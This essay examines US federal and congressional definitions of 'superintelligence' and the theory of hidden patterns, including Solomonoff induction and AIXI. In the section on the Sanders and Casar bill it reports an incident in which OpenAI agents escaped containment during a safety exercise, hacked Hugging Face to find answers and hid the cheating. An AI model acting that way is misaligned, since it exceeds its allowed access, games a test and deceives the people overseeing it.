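Since September 2026, US federal agencies have been required to call all AI "Super Intelligence", even spam filters. Two bills in Congress use "artificial superintelligence" for far more capable systems. But their definitions are closer to what researchers call AGI than to Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts.

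### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on September 29, 2026. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the rule applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words.

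The order defines SI as whatever the U.S. Code, at *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, already calls artificial intelligence. Clause 3 of that section covers any "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options for information or action. Like the OECD and EU definitions, this one sets no minimum level of ability, so a system can count as SI without being especially intelligent.

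Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) used the same clause to define "artificial intelligence", so the new name covers the same systems. If an agency announces that Super Intelligence has found a new pattern in tax returns, the system could be ordinary software.

Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the White House's main argument for the new name is that the most advanced systems now go far beyond copying human thinking or automating parts of it. Trump gave a simpler reason at the UN General Assembly a week before he signed the order, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to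 "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", and the order cites no other consultation.

The White House's argument is about frontier systems, but the new name applies to everything the statute covers. Renaming only the frontier systems would have made more sense. The word "artificial" also implies no limit on a system's ability, because it describes how the system was made.

Stanciuc reports that Trump posted a document about the new era with his own signature and those of six technology leaders. Mark Zuckerberg's is among them, although he told investors in 2025 that superintelligence meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

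### Compliance and the missing definition

Giella found in December 2026 that officials had mostly complied. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but several agencies use both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but later uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

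In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on September 30 for state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. That usage would be much closer to how researchers use the word.

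The statutory definition could still change. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose a statutory definition of SI, including any changes to the current definition of AI. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, although he may have submitted one privately. A proposal would have no legal effect until Congress passed it. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on September 23, but the firm's summary of the speech covers only policy, such as economic growth and avoiding new international bodies, and gives little idea of how he would distinguish SI from other software.

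Until then, the practical problem is mostly confusion. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, exactly a year before Trump signed his order. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a program to test AI systems whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request, and anyone who released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, and would develop options for preventing or managing that, including nationalization.

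Under the bill, AI is artificial superintelligence if it "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of three characteristics:

1. It can enable a device or program to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can enable a device or program to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
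3. It can enable a device or program to potentially alter or improve itself, without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The first characteristic, working "effectively for long stretches", doesn't specify how many hours count as long. GPT-6 Astra can work alone for many hours if a lower success rate is acceptable, but for little more than one hour if it has to be more reliable. Whether it meets the description therefore depends on the success rate a regulator picks.

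The second definition doesn't specify which humans. If it means median adults, a system that merely matches them on most cognitive tasks qualifies, and DeepMind's researchers would call that system an AGI. The standard is much higher if it means the best specialists in each field. The plain wording fits median adults better, because lawmakers who mean experts would normally mention them.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" mean that nobody has to show that a system escapes human control. But it also makes danger part of the definition, which is odd for a description of intelligence, though less odd in a bill about risk. If a developer could prove that its system would never escape human control, the system wouldn't count as artificial superintelligence under S. 2938, even if it outperformed researchers in every field.

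The phrase "can easily be modified" could matter more than any of the three. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a fairly small change to the software around a model can make a big difference to what it can do. A test of the model as sold might miss those added abilities. But the bill doesn't specify who must find the change easy, and a change that takes a frontier lab an afternoon may be impossible for everyone else.

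The bill may also have a loophole, because its definition of AI, like the one in the U.S. Code, refers to "human-defined objectives". A developer whose superintelligence had adopted its own objectives, which is what the sponsors fear, could argue that the system isn't legally AI. The argument is probably weak, because the system could still pursue objectives that people gave it. The OECD's 2023 wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", avoids the problem.

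### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

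A system counts if it meets either of two tests. In the summary they released first, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe them roughly as follows:

- The system has, or can easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
- The system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

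The sponsors may have dropped "match" from the first test by the time the bill came out, or reporters may have shortened the phrase. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), both use "exceeds".

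Dropping "match" would exclude a system that only equals people, but not everything called AGI, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform" humans at most economically valuable work. In rich countries, most of that work is cognitive, so a company that announced it had reached AGI under the charter would come close to admitting to conduct the bill makes a crime.

The change from "a broad range" to "most" could matter more, because forty kinds of office task are arguably a broad range but far from most of what people can do.

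The second test doesn't mention human-level performance. It would cover a system that is dangerous because it is extremely good at a few things, the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. Read literally, it could also cover a system that is mediocre at most cognitive tasks. "Undermining" is its broadest word, since a good propaganda tool might undermine a government. But the word appears only as an example of "the disempowerment of humanity", and a court would probably interpret it that way.

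The bill also has two provisions that apply earlier than the ban on superintelligence. The first would immediately pause development of systems whose training takes $10^{25}$ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The second concerns what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions, and reports that Casar described a ban on systems that show them. Stan instead calls self-modification a warning sign that the department would watch for.

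If the precursors do trigger a ban, the bill would cover some AI systems that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident Sanders cited in his announcement, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating, which looks a lot like deceiving humans.

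### What each definition covers

The table applies the definitions to a spam filter, a current frontier model, a system that only matches the median adult on most cognitive tasks, and a hypothetical system that outperforms whole research fields in virtually every subject. The last two columns cover only the bill's main definition of superintelligence and leave out the pause and the precursors.

| System | Executive order | S. 2938 | Sanders and Casar's summary | Their bill, as the press described it |
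|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |
| Equal to the median adult | Yes | Only if also autonomous and hard to control | Yes | Unclear |
| Better than whole research fields | Yes | Yes, unless reliably controllable | Yes | Yes |

A spam filter that learned from examples fits the statutory definition because people define its objective, it predicts which messages are junk, and its decisions change what appears in an inbox. The order's label therefore applies to both the first and last rows of the table and can't be used to tell them apart. The bills clearly exclude the filter.

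Astra is the hardest case to classify because it excels at mathematics but fails more than half of a test of routine office processes. Whether it qualifies depends on how one counts domains. A standard of "most" domains probably excludes it, but "a broad range" might not, since mathematics, programming and writing are already fairly varied. S. 2938 also requires long autonomous work and a plausible way to escape control through self-modification. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that such agents can evade oversight, but they did so without changing their own functions.

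The hypothetical system easily passes the performance tests. It would almost certainly pass the self-modification test too, because it outperforms everyone at AI research. A lab might keep it from acting on its own, but giving it the tools to do so would probably count as an easy modification.

### How broad a legal definition should be

The case for a broad definition is that a ban has to take effect before the danger exists. The bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which may be impossible if the system already plans better than its supervisors. Regulators who waited for proof of superintelligence might also get it too late, because nobody knows how to measure general intelligence far above the human level. Sanders compares the situation to racing toward a cliff, where easing off the gas isn't enough. Some employees of AI companies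 agree with him, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and supported the bill, arguing that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong".

However, a definition that includes human-level AI may cover products that millions of people already use. The prison sentences make this problem more serious, because US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a developer can't reliably tell in advance whether a new model will match humans across "a broad range" of tasks. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but that reassurance is about the temporary pause, not the permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more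 measured approach".

The argument for acting early seems right, but it doesn't require a broad definition of superintelligence. The pause and the charters already apply earlier, and they depend on the amount of computation used in training, which developers can calculate before they start. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days and $10^{26}$ in about 290. With 100,000 chips, roughly the minimum that Nvidia's chief executive gave for Astra's training, each would take a tenth of the time. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. But a computing threshold is much easier to enforce than "match or exceed", so it seems better to use one for the early controls and keep the word "superintelligence" for systems that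 clearly exceed people.

The European Union's AI Act, already in force, does not use the word "superintelligence". Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares models with other models, regulators don't have to decide which humans to compare them with. But this standard rises with every new frontier model, so a model could fall below it without becoming less dangerous.

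Neither US bill is close to becoming law. The Associated Press said the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

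## What a hidden pattern is

Most definitions of ASI compare a machine with people across tasks in general. Finding patterns that people can't perceive is a more specific ability. A pattern is a regularity in data that lets someone describe the data more briefly or predict it better than chance. A hidden pattern is a real pattern that people don't detect unaided.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

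In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used pictures of 900 dots to ask when a pattern is real. A computer program printed each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black bars, and flipped some dots at random. The simplest way to send such a picture is to list the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits. The sender could instead give the rule for the bars and a list of the flipped dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

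Noise makes the saving smaller. Naming one wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. If the program flips each dot with a probability of one half, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and the rule for the bars is useless. Dennett included a picture so noisy that nobody could tell it from random dots.

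The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a general measure based on the same idea. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a random thousand-digit number with a thousand 9s in a row. A one-line program can print the 9s, but the shortest program for the random number has to contain more or less the whole number.

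Most strings are like the random number, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A large saving is therefore good evidence that the data aren't random, as long as nobody designed the programming language to suit the data. The choice of language has a limited effect on complexity. If a 1,000-bit program can translate from one language to another, switching to the second language adds at most 1,000 bits to the complexity of any string, which matters a lot for a short string but hardly at all for a large database.

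Whether people notice a pattern depends on how the data is presented. Dennett points out that if someone wrote his dots as a series of digits and letters, most readers would see no pattern, even though the information would be the same. It also depends on what people already know. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse with randomly placed pieces.

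A person can find a pattern in what someone else treats as noise. Dennett imagines two men who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that it is often wrong. Brown has found a regularity in Jones's errors, so he is wrong less often but has to calculate much more. Both patterns are real, and both men make money. What everyone else treats as noise is probably a good place to start looking for hidden patterns.

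### Detecting, predicting and explaining

Someone can detect a pattern without being able to make useful predictions from it. Suppose a doctor notices that a rare disease affects two people in 100,000 in one town and one in 100,000 elsewhere. If the difference is real, she has detected a pattern, but her best prediction for each resident is still that they won't get the disease.

Prediction doesn't require a correct explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with a model that put the Earth at the center. Explanations can also exist without good predictions. Geologists know why earthquakes happen, but they can't predict the day of the next large one.

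Prediction is the easiest of these three abilities to test. The philosopher James W. McAllister notes that Dennett had two criteria for telling real patterns from spurious ones, economy of description and projectability. Projectability is roughly whether the pattern carries over to new cases. A rule can describe the existing data very briefly and still fail on the next batch, so projectability has to be tested on new data.

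If a machine passes that test but can't explain its pattern in terms people understand, the pattern is still partly hidden. People can use the predictions, but they can't easily tell when the pattern will stop holding.

### Five reasons people miss a pattern

People miss patterns for at least five reasons:

- The signal is outside the human senses. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't.
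- The signal is spread over many weak cues. Thousands of genetic variants affect height, and most of them change it by a few millimeters or less.
- There is too much data to read. Suppose two supposedly unrelated companies gave the same phone number on their tax returns. Anyone with both returns on the desk could notice, but reading a million returns at five minutes each would take one person about 42 working years.
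- Finding the pattern takes too long a computation. A short program can turn a 40-bit starting number into a billion digits that look random. Someone who has the program but not the starting number can try all 1.1 trillion possibilities. At one a minute, that would take a person two million years. A computer that tried a million a second would need 13 days.
- Nobody thought to look. Dennett's example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule.

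In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbors are on. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells work as a general-purpose computer, so an arrangement could play chess against itself. It might need around ten trillion cells, and would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. An observer who had never thought of a chess computer would probably learn nothing from staring at it, but one who guessed what it was could predict much of its behavior by working out good chess moves, without calculating what every cell would do.

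Several of these reasons can apply at once. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of pi. The rule is short, but to find it a person would have to think of pi and of taking every 74th digit, then do a long calculation.

When someone claims that a machine has found a hidden pattern, it is important to say why the pattern was hidden, because most of the possible reasons don't take much intelligence to overcome. An ultraviolet camera can show the patterns on the flowers, and ordinary software can compare phone numbers or try out starting numbers, although no computer can try them all if the starting number has several hundred bits. A superintelligence would seem to have the clearest advantage over today's software when finding the pattern requires an idea that nobody has had.

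### Adding up weak cues

A pattern made up of many weak cues can be obvious in the data as a whole but nearly invisible in any one part.

Suppose a cue agrees with the right answer to a yes-or-no question 52% of the time, when a coin flip would agree 50% of the time. Anyone who relied on it would get two extra answers right in every hundred, which is nearly useless. It is also hard to notice. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in an observed percentage, and for a coin flip over $n$ cases it is

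$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 2,500 cases this comes to 0.01, or one percentage point, so a cue that scores 52% is two standard errors above chance, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need 125 working days to see 2,500, and she would have to remember the cue and the outcome for each one. Even then, a cue whose true accuracy is 52% would reach that minimum only about half of the time, because its score in any sample is as likely to fall below 52% as above it.

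Now suppose there are 1,001 cues of this kind and they are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by another no more likely. We take a majority vote. On average $1001 \times 0.52 \approx 520.5$ cues are right, and the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{1001 \times 0.52 \times 0.48} \approx 15.8$$

The vote is correct if at least 501 cues are right. The average number of right cues is 20 above a cutoff of 500.5, or about 1.27 standard deviations. A normally distributed value is above the point 1.27 standard deviations below its average about 90% of the time, so the vote is right in about 90% of cases. It would typically get 18 of the first 20 cases right, and someone flipping a coin would do that well about once in 5,000 tries.

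Real cues usually share some of their errors. If a thousand measurements come from the same contaminated blood sample, many of them will be wrong together. When the errors of every pair of cues have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of correct cues is $1 + 1000\rho$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The table shows roughly how this affects the vote.

| Correlation between cues | Equivalent number of independent cues | How often the vote is right |
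|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% |

A correlation of 0.01 between cues is far too small for anyone to notice in everyday life, yet it removes most of the gain from combining them. Adding more cues doesn't help much, because at that correlation, combining even an unlimited number would give the right answer only about 66% of the time.

Any spreadsheet can count the votes, but it is harder to measure a thousand cues whose errors are nearly independent and to learn which answer each one favors. Some useless cues will also be included, because among 1,000 cues with no connection to the answer, about 23 would score at least two standard errors above chance by luck. This is one source of spurious patterns.

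### The ideal pattern-finder

If computing power were unlimited, there would be a general recipe for finding patterns. It starts from a problem familiar from intelligence tests, such as continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, points out that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the data equally well, and people choose 10 because its rule is simpler.

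In 1964, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a method, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every explanation a computer program could express, including those that give only probabilities. Each explanation starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so every additional bit halves the weight. If the long formula takes 40 bits more than "add two", it starts with about a trillionth of the weight. After each observation, the method multiplies each explanation's weight by the probability the explanation gave to what happened. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the explanations' predictions. If the next number is 58, the weight of "add two" drops to zero, while the long formula remains possible.

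Solomonoff proved that this method's total error is limited, even on a sequence that never ends. The error at each step is the square of the gap between the probability the method gave and the true probability. The expected total of these errors is at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the true process in bits, plus a constant. For a process that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe, the limit is about 700 plus the constant, no matter how long the process runs. The gaps must therefore shrink toward zero. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) mentions a second guarantee, that no computable predictor beats the method on any sequence by more than a constant factor.

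These guarantees require only that a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities behind the data, but they are weaker than they may sound. The method learns the true probabilities, which for a fair coin are 50%, so it never gets good at predicting coin flips. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors will happen, and a process can be simple for a million steps and then change completely. The bound guarantees little for short or very complicated data. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

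Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also doubts that the theory justifies preferring simple explanations. The method is reliable in the long run because it gives every computable explanation some weight, and many other ways of dividing up the weight would do that too. This seems right, but the weights still matter a lot in the short run, since they determine how many errors the method may make before it becomes reliable.

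### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Solomonoff induction only predicts. To measure intelligence in general, Legg and Hutter consider an agent that also acts and receives rewards. Its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
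- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score, called its universal intelligence.

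The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that just tracks which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The measure therefore gives much more weight to breadth than to brilliance at one task.

AIXI, the Universal AI that Genewein and colleagues place at the end of their continuum of intelligence, has the highest possible score. It weights every computable environment as Solomonoff induction does, works out all the possible futures for each action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI does best on average over all these environments, but not in every one. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a stranger offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. It is sensible to accept each note, but if the stranger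 plans to shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth, a fool who says no does better.

The score has two weaknesses that matter for hidden patterns. First, complex environments barely affect it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. An agent could therefore be excellent at finding complicated patterns and score barely higher for it.

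Second, the score depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which the language has a very short program for a world where everything is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but any action brings zero reward forever. AIXI would give this world a large weight. As long as doing nothing brought it some reward, it would never act, so it would never learn that acting doesn't have this effect. The paper also proves that, with a suitably bad language, AIXI scores close to the minimum while an agent of one's choice scores close to the maximum.

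The choice of language matters less for prediction than for action. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence with a fixed computable rule, changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. This is because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, while an agent has to try an action to find out what it does.

### Why nobody can build the ideal

No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure of finding the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to run all the shorter programs, and some of them never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify the ones that run forever. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program for some data knows that the complexity is at most 500 bits, but usually can't rule out a shorter program. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that there is no pattern. Legg and Hutter point out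 that data can likewise pass all randomness tests and still contain some deeper structure.

Solomonoff induction, the Legg-Hutter score and AIXI all rely on this complexity, so no computer can calculate them either. Computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, eventually as closely as one likes. But Sterkenburg points out that nobody can tell how close an approximation is at a given time, and that a later one may be worse than an earlier one.

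Sterkenburg also presents a more general argument, based on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor never learns. The sequence is built one digit at a time, by running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down a digit that it gave a probability of 50% or less. The sequence follows an exact rule, and a slightly larger program that contains a copy of the predictor can predict every digit.

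Every machine, from a spam filter to a superintelligence, has patterns that are hidden from it, and some of them are simple for a slightly different machine. The sequence in the proof is contrived because its source has to run a copy of the predictor. Nothing in nature is likely to do that, but a rival with a copy of your trading software could.

### How real machines compare with the ideal

The theory has some connection to current AI. Developers train language models on a huge variety of text and score their next-word predictions with the logarithmic rule that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Suppose a model is trained on many examples, each generated by a process picked at random according to fixed weights. The best-scoring model predicts like a weighted average of all the processes, with the weights updated on the data so far. If the initial weights are Solomonoff's, this is Solomonoff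 induction. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that training on internet text is a limited approximation of the ideal and improves with scale. They also say that this argument is incomplete and that the most direct approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

A real model will always fall somewhat short of the best possible score. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Let $\eta$ be the shortfall in bits, added up over the whole sequence and averaged over the training mix. If the tests come from the same mix, the additional prediction error is on the order of $\eta$, so a nearly ideal model predicts nearly ideally. In one particular environment $\mu$, however, it can be on the order of

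$$\eta \times 2^{K(\mu)}$$

For a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit and an environment that takes 30 bits to describe, the bound is about a million. Li and Teng prove that in each of infinitely many environments, a model this close to the ideal on average can do as badly as the bound allows.

The proof modifies an ideal predictor so that it guesses at random for a long time after an opening sequence that almost never occurs in the training mix. Because the opening is so rare, this change hardly affects the predictor's average score. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor repeatedly guesses at random.

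This worst case doesn't show that any existing model fails in this way. Nobody can measure how far a model is from the ideal, because nobody can compute the ideal. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer too much from high average scores. Patterns that people have missed are likely to be in unusual data or to need complicated descriptions, and a good average guarantees the least in those cases.

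Li and Teng suggest adding training data for tasks that are important but rare, which gives those tasks more weight and so tightens the bound. Developers can do this only for tasks they know about, which excludes patterns nobody has thought to look for. Training on the output of randomly generated programs, which Li and Teng also discuss, avoids this problem in principle. But a random generator very rarely produces long programs, so complicated patterns would still get very little weight.

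## The argument that a superintelligence would see what humans miss

Popular explainers usually assume that a superintelligence would find patterns people can't. Mucci and Stryker (2023), in IBM's introduction to ASI, write that it could analyze any amount of data with a speed and precision "that we can't yet comprehend", and that it might reach solutions people can't imagine. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* also expects an ASI to handle far more data than people can, and attributes this to the chemical and biological limits of the human brain.

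Neither page spells out the steps in between. A full version of the argument would look something like this:

1. The world contains regularities that nobody has discovered.
2. Human limits, such as a small working memory and slow reading, explain why many of them are still undiscovered.
3. A machine can lack those limits.
4. The data needed to find the regularities is available.
5. The machine can tell real regularities from chance ones.
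6. Therefore, an ASI would find many patterns that people can't.

There are almost certainly regularities that nobody has discovered yet. People find new ones all the time, and it's very unlikely that they have just found the last one.

It is much less clear how many patterns remain to be found. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 measurements for each patient. There are 499,500 pairs of measurements, about 166 million groups of three, and about 41 billion groups of four. A researcher who checked one group of four every second without stopping would need about 1,300 years. So people have examined almost none of the combinations, but most of them probably contain no real pattern. If all of them were meaningless, more than 900 million groups of four would score at least two standard errors above chance by luck. A machine that couldn't tell real patterns from chance ones would therefore be useless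 here, however much data it could read.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

TechTarget defines ASI as able to "perform any cognitive function better than a human". Finding patterns is a cognitive function, so an ASI would by definition be better at it than people are, and no evidence about brains or computers could show otherwise. The definition by Genewein and colleagues implies nearly the same thing, because it requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. The word "virtually" allows for an ASI that is bad at finding patterns, but this is hard to imagine because so many other tasks depend on patterns.

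This objection is correct, but it leaves two questions open. One is how much there is to find. Past winning numbers in a fair lottery don't help anyone predict future ones, however good they are at finding patterns. An ASI could also be far better than people at finding patterns and still find few new ones, if people had already found most of those in the available data.

The other question is whether anyone can build such a system. A "cure-all", defined as a drug that cures every disease, would cure cancer, but it doesn't follow that such a drug exists. The premises about human limits and machines matter because they don't depend on how "superintelligence" is defined. They are about memory, reading and copying, which researchers can measure.

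### Human memory and reading

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reviews some estimates of its size. The psychologist George Miller suggested about seven unrelated items, such as digits. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four "chunks", or meaningful groups, so someone might remember the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 as four familiar numbers. The limit also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colors and one or two shaded cubes. Some of this capacity comes from silently repeating the items. When experimenters prevented that, participants recalled about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

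Hidden patterns often depend on several variables at once, so the more relevant limit is how many variables a person can relate to one another. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a fertilizer might help only in wet years. If that is true only on sandy soil, the interaction involves three variables.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues gave people bar graphs of such interactions and asked them to complete descriptions to match. People usually cope with a small working memory by solving a problem in pieces, but that was difficult here because they had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were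 30 academics, one of whom said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". The study is small, but a lack of education is unlikely to explain the limit it found. The hospital's data contains more than 8 trillion groups of five measurements.

Reading is slow as well. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English nonfiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Someone who read nonfiction for eight hours every day for 60 years would read about 2.5 billion words. Genewein and colleagues mention AI training datasets of up to three trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At the usual ratio of roughly three quarters of a word per token, reading that much would take about 900 such lifetimes. Even at 800 words per minute, which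 Education Progress gives as the upper limit for reading under laboratory conditions, it would take about 270.

These limits apply to one person working unaided. Groups of people divide the reading, write things down and use statistical software, which can easily test a five-way interaction. The measurements are therefore good evidence about why nobody notices such patterns by looking, but weaker evidence about why science as a whole has missed them. Perhaps nobody thought to run the test, or two hospitals never combined their records.

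### What digital minds can do instead

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. Thinking speed is one of them. The others that matter most for finding patterns are these:

- Bandwidth. Current language models can take in several books within seconds, and a system with suitable sensors could take in measurements just as quickly.
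- Memory. Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
- Copying. A developer can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and can run as many copies as the hardware allows.
- Shared experience. Copies can exchange full records of what they saw and did. If they are similar enough, they can even pool the changes that learning would make to their weights.

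The last two could make a big difference for weak cues. The doctor with 20 patients a day needed 125 working days to see enough patients for such a cue to stand out from chance. A thousand copies of an AI doctor, working at the same pace, would see that many in an hour. Human doctors can also pool their cases, but only the details that somebody thought to write down.

Sharing also has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the drug will seem to cause deaths. More records like these would make an AI more confident in this mistake.

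If Anyone Builds It goes further and argues that machines could get near the limits of physical possibility where brains fall far short of them. It points out that the laws of physics allow minds that never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. This supports the premise that a machine *can* lack human limits. But existing machines have limits of their own. For example, released models cannot learn anything lasting from their users, and a system that reads a million patient files but retains nothing from them the next day is a poor substitute for an experienced doctor.

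### Whether narrow bandwidth is a strength

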